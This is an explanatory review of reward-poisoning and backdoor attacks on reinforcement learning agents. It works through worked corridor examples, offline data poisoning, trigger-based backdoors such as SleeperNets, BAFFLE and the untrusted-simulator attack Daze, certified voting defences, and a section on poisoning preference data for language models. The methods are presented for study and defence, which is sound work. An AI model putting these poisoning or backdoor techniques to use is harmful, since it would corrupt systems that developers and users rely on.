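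The proof of the other direction is by contradiction. It starts from the assumption that ε* is negative but an attacker can still make a learner called LSVI-UCB follow the target policy while rarely changing its rewards. LSVI-UCB estimates Q-values from the features and adds a bonus to actions it is unsure about. Because it follows the target policy almost all the time and the attacker rarely interferes, its estimates for the target actions approach the true values. It keeps choosing these actions even though the others receive larger bonuses, so its estimates for the others can't be higher. The learned weights would then satisfy the program's conditions with ε at zero or above, which contradicts the assumption that ε* is negative. A similar but shorter argument rules out ε* = 0.

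This second half of the proof covers only one learner and a modified version of it, whose pull towards small weights is stronger and increases over time. Other learners may still be vulnerable. If the robot with three speeds kept a separate table entry for each, an attacker could report 0 for slow and fast, and the robot would learn to prefer medium. The learners in the proof are protected by their assumption that rewards follow a straight line.

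### Does the program recover the limit for tables?

A value table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair. Here, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues replace the third condition with the attack limit Δ and report that ε* = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), where Δ₃ is the limit above which the fixed attack succeeds. So ε* is positive exactly when the fixed attack succeeds. In the corridor with Δ = 0.1, ε* is 0.024, which equals left's lead over right under the fixed attack.

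That is the lead this particular attack achieves, but other attacks can do better. The formula gives a negative ε* at Δ = 0.07, yet fixed attacks in the corridor already work from Δ = 0.064. The fixed attack also rewards the agent for bumping into the wall, which breaks the program's second condition. If bumping has to remain worthless, the attacker must bring the value of going right below 0. This requires 2.71Δ to exceed 0.81, so Δ must be at least 0.30. The limit of 0.077 therefore applies to attackers who are willing to change the rewards indefinitely, and the limit of 0.30 to those who want their average change to shrink to zero.

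The program also covers the two-room example. With rewards held between 0 and 1, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report ε* = −0.1, which is 0.5 minus 0.6. This result requires that the agent can start in either room. If it always starts in A, the target policy never visits B, so the program lets the attacker falsify the rewards there and the attack becomes possible.

### Does the test predict which attacks succeed?

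Few real tasks are exactly linear, so the researchers trained a neural network to find features that make a task approximately linear. Because the training is partly random, different runs on the same task produced different features. The program rated some of the resulting versions of the task vulnerable and others robust. For each of four tasks, the researchers collected 100 versions of each kind and attacked a learner in each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

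In Half-Cheetah, the attacker wanted a simulated two-legged robot to run backwards. In Mountain Car, it wanted a car to climb the wrong hill, and in Pendulum, it wanted a pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright. On the large Frozen Lake map, the researchers counted the attack as successful if the agent did not reach the goal. They also checked whether the total change to the rewards levelled off, as it should in a vulnerable task. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction:

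| Task | Rated vulnerable: agent adopted the attacker's goal | Rated vulnerable: cost levelled off | Rated robust: agent did not adopt the goal | Rated robust: cost did not level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 98% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 100% | 93% | 95% |

The predictions were usually right, but attacks still succeeded on 12 of the 100 versions of Mountain Car that were predicted to be robust. The criterion for Frozen Lake is also easy to meet, because even an agent that has learned nothing rarely reaches the goal.

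A more serious limitation is that the same program produced both the prediction and the attack in this test. If the program finds no good false rewards, an attack based on its answer can be expected to fail, but a different attack might do better. Every task also appears in both halves of the table, so robustness is a property of the features rather than of Frozen Lake or Mountain Car themselves. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that the guarantee may not carry over to the original environment.

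Further tests measured how sensitive the prediction is to errors, using artificial tasks with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 features. With strong noise added to the reward weights, the prediction stayed correct in at least 98% of the clear cases, but in only 60% of cases where ε* was within 0.1 of zero. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed the prediction, but even small errors in the features often did. This sensitivity to feature errors is a problem in practice because the neural network has to guess the features.

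### Do larger value gaps protect the agent?

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* recommends designing rewards so that the best action in each state is far better than the others. The limits are proportional to the gaps between the best action and the others, so doubling every gap doubles the change the attacker needs to make.

The simplest way to widen the gaps is to multiply all rewards by the same number. If the goal in the corridor is worth 10 instead of 1, an attacker needs a Δ of 0.64 instead of 0.064 to keep the agent at the wall. This helps if the attacker's limit stays the same. For example, if the false reward of 2.123 that glitches produced on Slooff and colleagues' chip didn't change with the scale, multiplying the rewards by 14 would stop one such reading from reversing the order in cell 1 at α = 0.5.

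Scaling up the rewards often doesn't make an agent harder to redirect, because the amount by which the attacker can change them grows too. If a vehicle's reward depends on its GPS distance from the destination, doubling the reward per metre also doubles the effect of each metre of error the attacker adds. Scaling also doesn't help against an attacker who can replace the reward with any number.

Designers can also penalise particular mistakes. A penalty of 0.1 for bumping into the wall leaves the best route unchanged, widens the gap in cell 1 from 0.081 to 0.181 and raises the Δ needed to hold the agent there from 0.064 to 0.142. But an attacker who only wants to keep the agent from the goal can make it walk back and forth between cells 1 and 2, which takes a Δ of 0.076. To protect the whole route, the designer would have to know and penalise every wrong move, which would leave little for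 the agent to learn.

A small penalty for every move except the one that reaches the goal requires no such knowledge. In the corridor, a penalty of 0.1 doubles every gap and every limit, but widens the range of rewards by only a tenth. However, it can change the task. On the large *Frozen Lake* map without slipping, the goal is 14 moves from the start and the nearest hole is 5 moves away. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1 per move, including the move into a hole, the return is −0.49 for walking to the goal and −0.41 for walking into the hole, so the agent would learn to walk into the hole even without an attack.

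Widening the gaps by other means can make the agent look safer without making it much harder to attack. The update rule of Bellemare and colleagues, for example, raises the gap in cell 1 tenfold, but the required Δ is still 0.064, because an attacker who wants to hold the agent at the wall must still make bumping into it forever worthwhile. Lowering γ to 0.5 raises the guaranteed safe limit in the corridor from 0.004 to 0.031, but the smallest successful fixed attack only rises from 0.064 to 0.067.

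## What can an attacker do by altering recorded training data?

Engineers use offline training where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, and they often get the recorded data from someone else. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *BAFFLE* that almost anyone can contribute a data set to an open-source community. An attacker may therefore not need access to the agent, its computer or its environment.

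Having the whole data set also makes an attack easier to plan. An attacker who poisons rewards step by step has to wait until the agent visits the right cells. An attacker who holds all the data the agent will learn from can run the learning algorithm in advance, check which policy it produces and adjust the records until it produces the intended one. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) also reports that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that protecting an agent against poisoning is strictly harder offline than online, at least in linear Markov decision processes.

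### The cheapest false rewards

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that learns in two steps. The agent first estimates the environment from the data, using the average recorded reward for each move and how often each outcome followed it. It then calculates the best policy for this estimated environment. The attacker knows the algorithm and changes only the recorded rewards.

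The attacker looks for the smallest change that meets three conditions:

- The estimated reward for each move is the average of its recorded rewards, including the false ones.
- The Q-values fit these estimated rewards through the Bellman equation.
- In every state, the target action's Q-value exceeds every other by at least a chosen margin.

The attacker already knows which action must be best in each state, so it can replace the maximum over actions in the Bellman equation with that action's value. This removes the difficulty the maximum would cause and makes all three conditions linear. The problem is therefore convex, and standard software can find the best solution.

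Suppose the data for the corridor consist of six records, one for each move in each cell. The attacker wants the agent to go left in cell 1, into the wall, and right in the other cells, with a margin of 0.01. The best attack depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change:

| What the attacker minimises | Left in cell 1 | Right in cell 1 | Right in cell 2 | Right in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
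| Largest single change | +0.065 | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.065 |
| Sum of squared changes | +0.080 | −0.008 | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| Total change | +0.082 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward for bumping into the wall has the most influence because the agent would collect it forever. An attacker who minimises the total change therefore alters only that reward. Ma and colleagues note that such sparse attacks can be easier to carry out and harder to detect. If the data contained 100 records of the bump, the attacker could add 0.082 to each or 8.2 to just one, since the agent uses only the average.

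Ma and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem has a solution for every target policy if the data contain every action in every state at least once and the attacker may change rewards by any amount. They also show that the smallest limit on the change to any single reward that still lets the attack succeed is between (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap the attacker has to reverse, with the margin added to the gap. The limits for online attacks have the same factors, so the range is equally wide. In the corridor, the range is 0.005 to 0.086, and the true value is 0.065.

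### Tests on grids and a vehicle

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on two grids, with one record for every move in every cell. They measured an attack's size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

On one grid, the reward was -1 for entering an ordinary cell, -10 for entering a grey cell and 2 for reaching the goal. Judging from the published changes, the agent's normal route took 12 moves, and the route the attacker wanted took 4 but crossed two grey cells. The attack raised rewards along the short route and lowered them along the long one, with the largest changes near the start, where discounting has the least effect. The changes had a combined size of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards, and the agent took the attacker's route.

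By far the largest change added 2.139 to the reward for staying at the goal, where the true reward was always 0. The attacker's route reaches the goal eight moves earlier, so the agent would collect this extra reward for longer. Anyone who checked the rewards at the goal would probably notice the change.

The other grid had a nearby goal worth 1 and a more distant goal worth 2, with a penalty of 1 per step. The agent normally went to the nearer goal. An attacker could send it to the farther one by making changes to the rewards with a combined size of only 0.38, while the original rewards had a combined size of 11.09.

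The researchers also attacked a controller that steers a simulated vehicle to a fixed point. The controller learned from 400 records how the vehicle responds to forces and how costly each position is, and then used this to calculate how to steer. Changes to the rewards with a combined size of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, sent the vehicle close to a different point. The attacker can't choose just any target policy, because the controller can learn only policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost function.

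### Agents that stay close to the data

Many newer offline algorithms are *pessimistic*, meaning they avoid behaviour that the data do not cover well. If the corridor data contained only moves to the right, no false reward would make such an agent go left. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) therefore argues that a fixed data set can also make the attacker's task harder. An online attacker can steer an agent away from good behaviour so that the agent never sees it, but in a fixed data set the good moves remain on record even if the attacker changes their rewards.

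Their *Policy Contrast Attack* is for deep reinforcement learning and does not require the attacker to know the victim's algorithm:

1. The attacker reverses the sign of every reward and trains an agent on the result, which gives a bad policy that the data support.
2. It trains several good policies on the data.
3. It raises the rewards in records where the action resembles the bad policy's choice, and replaces the rewards with a low value where the action resembles a good policy's choice.

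Xu and colleagues tested the attack on simulated walking and hopping robots. The attacker and the victim always used different learning algorithms. The attacker could change the rewards by no more in total than reversing the sign of a random 30% of them would. The table gives the agents' scores after training, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. "Replay" data come from an agent that was still learning.

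| Robot and data | No attack | Policy Contrast Attack | Random 30% reversed | All rewards reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, medium and expert | 91.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 105.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 16.9 |
| Half-Cheetah, replay | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D, medium | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| Walker2D, replay | 80.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, replay | 85.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 0.7 |

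The attack lowered the total score across all six cases by 32%, compared with 15% for random reversal. But its effect varied greatly between cases, and in two of them, older attacks adapted from online training lowered the score more. One of these older attacks cut the score for Half-Cheetah with replay data to 1.7.

Surprisingly, the agent trained on the medium Walker2D data kept 83% of its score even when every reward had the wrong sign. A single, moderately good policy had produced all of this data, so it probably contained little bad behaviour for the agent to learn. This protects the agent only if the attacker can't alter the recorded states and actions.

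### Backdoors

An attacker who can alter recorded observations as well as rewards can plant a backdoor that makes the agent take an action the attacker chose whenever it sees a trigger. Ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor because they do not include the trigger. The attacker therefore wants a high success rate when the trigger is present and a normal return when it is absent. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training steps that the attacker alters.

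*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) describes an attack on agents that are still exploring, rather than agents that learn from a fixed data set. But the attacker, who has broken into the training computer, waits until an episode ends and alters the record before the agent learns from it.

Suppose that the trigger is a sticker, that the attacker wants the agent to go left when it sees one, and that the agent already knows the correct values for the corridor. The agent has moved right from cell 1 to cell 2, and the attacker adds a sticker to the record of cell 2. It then changes two rewards:

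- **The reward for the agent's move from cell 2.** The attacker sets this to 1 for left and 0 for right, and then subtracts the discounted value of the next cell. Going left earns 1 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.271 and leads to a cell with a discounted value of 0.729, so its total value is 1. Going right earns 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9 and has a total value of 0.
- **The reward for the earlier move into cell 2.** The cell now has a value of 1 with the sticker, compared with 0.9 without it. The attacker subtracts 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from the reward, so the value of going right from cell 1 stays at 0.81.

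With these rewards, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0 in every cell with a sticker, whatever happens afterwards. The values in all other cells stay correct. The paper proves that the best policy for the altered task therefore always goes left in cells with a sticker and follows the best policy for the true task everywhere else. In practice the attacker doesn't know the values, so it waits for the episode to end and estimates them by adding up the rewards that the agent went on to collect.

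Earlier attacks, such as TrojDRL and BadRL, gave a fixed bonus for the target action and a fixed penalty for every other action. Rathbun and colleagues prove that this approach fails in some tasks. Later rewards can outweigh the bonus, or the bonus can make a slower route more attractive.

The researchers tested all three attacks on six tasks. The table shows how often agents took the target action in the three driving and navigation tasks when the trigger was present. The versions of TrojDRL and BadRL in this comparison did not control the agent's actions during training.

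| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a highway | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Navigating a robot car | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Car racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |

SleeperNets also reached a 100% success rate on the other three tasks, and without the trigger the poisoned agents earned at least 96.5% of the normal return on every task. In the highway task, altering 0.25% of the steps produced a success rate above 95%. When the attacker stopped poisoning whenever the success rate reached 100%, the poisoning rate fell as low as 0.001% in the video game Breakout and 0.0006% in a bitcoin trading task.

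### What happens when rewards must stay in range

These results depend on the attacker being able to choose any reward. In the video game Q\*bert, where the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A program that rejects rewards outside that range would detect them without false alarms.

In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) tested the attacks with all false rewards kept within the range of the true ones. In the highway task, the success rate of the SleeperNets attack fell to 1.5%, even with 10% of the steps poisoned.

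Q-Incept, the paper's own attack, gets around the limit by also changing the recorded action, without changing the agent's real movements. The attacker looks for moves that turned out well. If the agent went right from cell 2 and later reached the goal, the attacker adds the sticker and changes "right" to "left" in the record. The agent then learns that going left from a cell with a sticker leads towards the goal.

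In the highway task, Q-Incept succeeded 61.6% of the time, but this varied widely between training runs. In a robot car task, it succeeded 100% of the time with only 0.1% of steps poisoned, compared with 87% for SleeperNets. In a computer network defence task, it succeeded 93% of the time, but less than 5% when the researchers left out the false actions. As in the two-room example, the attacker had to change actions as well as rewards.

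The researchers suggest three reasons why the highway task is harder to attack. All its rewards are positive, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. Agents also learn the task quickly, and a crash ends the episode at once. Designers might be able to use such features to make other tasks harder to attack.

### Backdoors in published data and simulators

The attacker in *BAFFLE* needs only the data set. It first trains an agent to collect as little reward as possible, then uses that agent to find a bad action for any state. It selects 10% of the records at random. In each one, it adds the trigger to the state, replaces the action with the bad one and enters a reward higher than 75% of those in the original data.

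Gong and colleagues tested nine offline algorithms on three robot tasks and on lane driving in the CARLA simulator. In the driving task, the trigger was a white patch covering less than 1% of the camera image. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents' returns averaged 3.4% below normal. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, returns fell by 47.4% in the driving task and by 54–65% in the robot tasks. None of the nine algorithms was immune. Pessimism probably protects little against this attack, because the false records make the bad action look like familiar behaviour that earned a good reward.

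Further training on clean data improved the driving agents' performance when the trigger was present by only 1.2%. Two standard methods for finding poisoned records had average scores of only 0.07 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect. *CS-GBA* (2026) describes an attack that alters only 5% of the data, concentrating on the records that matter most for learning.

Someone who supplies the simulator can plant a backdoor without seeing or changing any rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, called Daze. If the agent sees the trigger but doesn't take the attacker's target action, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones, which usually lowers its reward. If it does take the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets it choose again with nothing else changed, so obeying the trigger doesn't lower its reward during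 training.

In simulation, Daze succeeded 92% of the time with a wheeled robot crossing an intersection and 93% of the time with a robot waiter. The researchers then transferred the policies to real robots. When the trigger appeared, the wheeled robot accelerated into another robot instead of avoiding it, and the waiter turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. The researchers recommend using simulators whose code the user can inspect, although an attacker could disguise malicious changes as the random variation that engineers often add to training.

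*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tests printed triggers on a real robot, where the attacker can change only some of the sensor readings. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) mentions InfrectroRL, an attack that requires no data because the attacker plants the backdoor directly in the parameters of a trained network.

Some defences try to detect or remove the trigger while the agent is in use, but Rathbun, Oprea and Amato warn that an attacker can design a trigger to evade these defences.

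### How much poisoned data can an agent tolerate?

A *certificate* is a proof that an agent's behaviour will stay the same under any change to the training data, provided the attacker alters no more than a certain amount of it. *COPA* obtains certificates by voting. It divides the recorded episodes into groups, using a fixed rule that assigns each episode based only on its own contents, and trains a separate policy on each group. In every state, the agent takes the action that most of these policies choose.

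Adding or removing an episode affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 40 of 50 policies choose right and 10 choose left. Moving one vote from right to left narrows the lead of 30 by two, so the agent will still go right after an attacker adds or removes any 14 episodes. Replacing an episode counts as removing one and adding another, so the guarantee covers seven replacements.

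The guarantee can grow with the size of the data set only if the number of groups grows too. With 50 groups, even a unanimous vote protects against only 24 added or removed episodes, or 12 replacements. Using more groups raises this limit but gives each policy less training data.

The certificate also counts an episode as altered if even one step is false. The attacker in *BAFFLE* alters 10% of steps at random. In the robot tasks, where an episode can last 1,000 steps, this would affect almost every long episode and probably every group, so the certificate would guarantee nothing. The certificate is more useful against an attacker who contributes a few bad episodes to a large collection.

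A guarantee for most states may not be enough for navigation, since a single wrong move can send an agent into a hole. *COPA* therefore also calculates a lower bound on the total reward. It finds every action the attacker could cause in each state, follows all the resulting routes and reports the lowest total reward. This calculation assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, so it would not apply to the slippery version of Frozen Lake.

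Wu and colleagues tested the method on two video games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a highway driving simulator. The guarantees were strongest in Freeway, where the best action often stays the same for several steps. Counting votes from several recent steps together strengthened them further. In Breakout and the driving simulator, where the right action changes more often, counting only the current step's votes often worked better.

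### Poisoned preferences in language models

Developers often train language models on records of which of two answers people preferred. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who reverses some of these preferences. The paper analyses a simplified model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features and is trained with Direct Preference Optimization, a common method. Each reversal changes the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the current weights. The attacker has to find reversals whose effects add up to the change that produces its target policy. Unlike a reward, a preference can't be altered slightly, so finding the smallest set of reversals is computationally hard in general, and for some targets no set works.

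## Do the learning algorithm and its exploration rate make a difference?

Q-learning, SARSA and related algorithms differ mainly in how they value the cell that a move leads to, so the same false entry in the value table can do a lot of damage under one update rule and little under another. None of the rules compared here is safest against every kind of false value. Exploring more helps an agent only if most of the experience it gains is true.

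### How a false entry enters the next update

In cell 3 of the corridor, going right is worth 1 and going left is worth about 0.8. When an agent moves into this cell, its update uses a single value for the cell. Q-learning takes the highest entry, and SARSA takes the entry for the action the agent chooses next. *Expected SARSA* averages all the entries, weighting each by the probability that the agent will choose that action. According to the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this average can make the updates less variable than SARSA's.

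At an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, an agent with two actions takes the one it rates higher 95% of the time. The table shows the value each rule uses for cell 3 if an attacker lowers the entry for right to −10 or raises the entry for left to 5:

| Update rule | Correct entries | Right lowered to −10 | Left raised to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| SARSA, 19 visits in 20 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
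| SARSA, 1 visit in 20 | 0.8 | −10 | 1 |
| Expected SARSA | 0.99 | 0.26 | 4.8 |

Q-learning uses only the highest entry, so the lowered one does not affect it. Expected SARSA weights the lowered entry at 5%, which gives 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.26.

This difference can change the route. Suppose both agents start from the same table and learn with α = 0.5. After one more move into cell 3, the entry for going right in cell 2 falls from 0.9 to 0.81 under Q-learning and to 0.57 under Expected SARSA. The entry for going left in cell 2 is 0.73, so the Expected SARSA agent turns back before it reaches the damaged cell. Such caution is useful beside a real cliff, but here there is no real danger to avoid. The Q-learning agent keeps entering cell 3 for a while, which gives it more chances to try going right there and repair the damaged entry.

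An inflated entry misleads all three algorithms, because the agent rates the inflated action best and even Expected SARSA gives it a weight of 95%. Lowering the exploration rate makes Expected SARSA less sensitive to entries that are too low (at ε = 0.01 it would use 0.75 instead of 0.26) but slightly more sensitive to entries that are too high.

The difference is greater for values that are not finite. Under Q-learning, negative infinity spreads to other cells only if every action in a cell has that value. Under Expected SARSA, one such entry is enough, because 5% of negative infinity is still negative infinity. A NaN in any action spreads too. Setting ε to 0 does not help if the program still multiplies every entry by its probability, because 0 × ∞ is NaN. These results follow from the arithmetic, as Slooff and colleagues did not test SARSA or Expected SARSA on their chip.

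### Why two tables give partial protection

Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it always picks the highest of several uncertain numbers. *Double Q-learning* keeps two value tables to counter this. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Eavesdropping in BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) trained simulated eavesdroppers with several algorithms and found that Double Q-learning produced more cautious behaviour than Q-learning or SARSA.

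In the standard version, each experience updates only one of the tables, chosen at random. To update table A, the agent finds the best next action in A but takes that action's value from B. It updates B the same way, with the tables swapped. To choose a move, it typically adds the two entries for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

Suppose an attacker raises the entry for left in cell 3 to 5, but only in table A. When the agent moves into the cell and updates A, it picks left and reads 0.8 from B. When it updates B, it picks right and reads the correct value of 1 from A. The false 5 does not reach another entry in either case.

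The false entry still affects the agent's moves, because the entries for left now add up to 5.8 and those for right to only 2. But the agent corrects this kind of error faster with two tables than with one. An agent with a single table that falsely values walking into the wall at 5 needs 36 bumps to recover. When there are two tables, A's false entry is updated using B, which is correct, so each update halves the error and five updates are enough. Only about half of the bumps update A, so the agent recovers after about ten.

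The protection fails if the attacker damages the entry for a move that is really the best. If the entry for right in cell 3 drops to −10 in table A, an update of B still picks right as the best move but takes its value, −10, from A. This lowers B's entry for moving into cell 3 from 0.9 to −4.05, whereas ordinary Q-learning would have lowered its entry only to 0.81. If the attacker writes infinity into the entry for the best move, it spreads in the same way.

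An attacker who can write to both tables can bypass the protection entirely. In a redundant design with three identical copies, a fault can be detected by comparing their entries, but this doesn't work with the two tables because they learn from different experiences and normally differ a little. Their one advantage over identical copies is that a single false reward enters only one table, though rewards that are false every time will still corrupt both.

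### Building the chance of an attack into the update

Instead of relying on such side effects, an algorithm can plan for an attack. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, assume that in each state an attacker may take control with probability κ and choose the action with the lowest Q-value. Their *κ-operator* includes this possibility in the value of the next state:

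value of next state = (1 − κ) · highest Q-value + κ · lowest Q-value

The Q-learning version is called Q(κ). Expected SARSA(κ) uses the usual weighted average in place of the highest Q-value. With κ = 0, both reduce to the original algorithms.

Suppose the best action in a cell beside a cliff is worth −10 and stepping over the edge is worth −110. Ordinary Q-learning values the cell at −10, while Q(κ) values it at −11 if κ is 0.01 and at −20 if κ is 0.1. If each step has a reward of −1, an agent with κ = 0.1 would take a detour of up to ten extra steps to avoid the cell. It learns this without experiencing an attack, but it must still discover the danger of the cliff in some other way, such as by exploring.

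Klima and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge for any fixed κ. If no entry in the table changes by more than some amount, the weighted average of the highest and lowest entries can't change by more than that amount either. The discount factor then shrinks the errors with each round of updates, as in ordinary Q-learning. This argument works only if the discount factor is below 1, but the experiments used 1.

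The researchers compared the two new algorithms with Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA in two tests. One was the textbook cliff walk described earlier. The other was a 6 × 6 grid with puddles, in which two agents jointly steer one robot and an attacker can take over one of the agents. All the algorithms explored at a rate of 0.1.

When attacks occurred on 10% of moves during training, the κ-algorithms earned more than Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA over the first 100 episodes. After 100,000 episodes, they still did better than Q-learning and SARSA and at least as well as Expected SARSA. SARSA's results were unstable because it learned different routes at different learning rates.

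In another test, the agents trained without attacks and then faced attacks on 0.1% to 20% of moves. The researchers set κ to the true attack rate. In the puddle world, Q(κ) performed best at every attack rate. On the cliff, the κ-algorithms were sometimes no better than SARSA or Expected SARSA, probably because the map has few safe routes.

A real defender would rarely know the attack rate, so the researchers also kept κ at 0.1 and varied the rate from 2.5% to 20%. The κ-algorithms still did better than the others in most cases, although in the cliff task they performed about as well as SARSA.

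*Learning robust policies when losing control*, by Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, describes an earlier version in which this caution lengthened the route. On a 10 × 10 grid with a penalty of 1,000 for stepping into a puddle, the learned route grew from 10 moves at κ = 0 to 13 at κ = 0.01, 15 at κ = 0.1 and 16 at κ = 0.3. These earlier tests also found a limit to how wrong κ can be, since at κ = 0.01, Q(κ) was the best algorithm only up to an attack rate of 5%.

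All these attacks change the agent's actions, not its table or rewards. If an attacker falsifies the table, the κ-operator can increase the damage. With κ = 0.1 and the entry for right in cell 3 lowered to −10, Q(κ) would value the cell at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.28, lower than Expected SARSA's 0.26. If the attacker instead raised the entry for left to 5, Q(κ) would offer hardly any protection, since it would value the cell at 4.6. A single entry of negative infinity would also spread to the value of every move that leads into the cell.

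### Tables and neural networks under the same bit flips

Wan and colleagues compared two versions of Q-learning on a 10 × 10 grid, one using a table and the other a neural network. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a trap and 0 for any other move. Both versions stored each number in 8 bits and trained for 1,000 episodes. The researchers either flipped random bits in a single episode or kept some bits stuck at 0 or 1 throughout training.

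With 1% of the bits affected, Wan and colleagues report these success rates after training:

| Fault | Value table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped in episodes 0–100 | 95% | 99% |
| Flipped in episodes 200–300 | 83% | 96% |
| Flipped in episodes 400–500 | 68% | 96% |
| Flipped in episodes 600–700 | 57% | 88% |
| Flipped in episodes 800–900 | 35% | 68% |
| Flipped in episodes 900–1,000 | 30% | 58% |
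| Stuck at 0 throughout | 47% | 51% |
| Stuck at 1 throughout | 40% | 0% |

If each of the 1,000 repetitions counts as one success or failure, the margin of error is about three percentage points for rates near 50%. The differences between early and late flips, and between tables and networks after late flips, are much larger.

Temporary faults did more damage the later they occurred, mainly because the agent had less time to recover. When the researchers flipped bits in episode 900 and let training continue for as long as necessary, both versions returned to a success rate above 95%, although the table needed about twice as many episodes as the network. With only 0.1% of the bits flipped, both versions ended with a success rate of at least 95% no matter when the fault occurred.

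Wan and colleagues attribute the network's faster recovery to its more advanced optimisation methods. Shared weights may also help, since one correction can improve the values of many cells at once. However, Slooff and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested linear Q-learning.

Bits that were stuck throughout training did less damage to the table than bits that flipped once near the end. If a stuck bit makes a cell on the usual route look bad, the agent can learn another route around it, but only while it is still exploring. Once the exploration rate had fallen, 1,000 more episodes brought little improvement if many bits were stuck.

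The network was far more sensitive than the table to bits stuck at 1. With 0.2% of the bits stuck at 1, the network's success rate fell to 39%, while the table's stayed at 98%. Most of the network's weights are close to zero and consist mainly of 0 bits, so a bit stuck at 1 can turn a small weight into a large one. That weight affects the calculations for many cells, whereas a false entry in a table directly affects only one.

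### How flipped rewards can defeat an agent

False rewards pose a different problem, because the evidence the agent would use to repair its table may itself be wrong. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2020) tested how SARSA copes with false rewards at different exploration rates. They generated 50 random grids of 20 × 20 cells, with goals 20 to 25 steps from the start. Reaching a goal earned 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and all other moves earned 0. One move in ten went in a direction the agent had not chosen.

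The attacker knows nothing about the agent. Whenever the agent reaches a goal, the attacker reverses the sign of the reward with a fixed probability. In the main experiments, the attack began after 1,000 episodes, when the agents had already learned a route. The learning rate was 0.125 and the discount factor 0.95.

With 30% of the goal rewards flipped, performance dropped sharply at every exploration rate. Agents with low exploration rates then partly recovered, but the attack destroyed the policy of agents that never explored. When the attacker flipped more than 40% of the rewards, all the learned policies failed.

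The goal's average reward stays positive until the attacker flips the sign of half the rewards. A goal worth 1 gives an average reward of 0.4 if 30% are flipped and 0.2 if 40% are flipped. Flipping shrinks every goal's average reward by the same factor, so the best route stays the same. In theory, an agent that keeps trying every action and gradually lowers its learning rate should still find that route.

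These agents had a constant learning rate of 0.125, which gives recent rewards a lasting influence. If the entry for the final move into the goal is 1, a flipped reward changes it to 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × (−1) = 0.75. After five flips in a row it is about 0.03, and after six it is −0.10.

An agent that always acts greedily gets stuck once the entry for the final move is negative. The values of moves that earn nothing shrink towards zero but don't fall below it by themselves, so the agent keeps choosing those moves and never receives the true rewards that would correct the entry. If the entry is positive, these values eventually shrink below it and the agent returns to the goal. A run of true rewards therefore doesn't keep the entry positive permanently, because the agent continues to reach the goal and eventually receives more false rewards.

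The number of flips needed is smaller if earlier flips have already lowered the entry. The table gives a rough calculation for a goal worth 1, starting from the average reward:

| Rewards flipped | Average reward | Flips in a row that make the entry negative | Average wait for such a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 5 | 111,000 visits to the goal |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 780 visits |
| 30% | 0.4 | 3 | 51 visits |
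| 40% | 0.2 | 2 | 9 visits |

This would explain why agents can fail well before the average reward becomes negative. It also fits Majadas and colleagues' findings on how many flips an attacker needs. At a flip rate of 30%, it took more than 1,000 flips to ruin the agents with the highest exploration rates. At 70%, fewer than 400 flips were enough for the agents that still followed a learned policy. Flipping every reward required only about half as many, because uninterrupted flips give the agent no chance to correct its table. Once the agent stops reaching the goal, there are no more rewards to flip.

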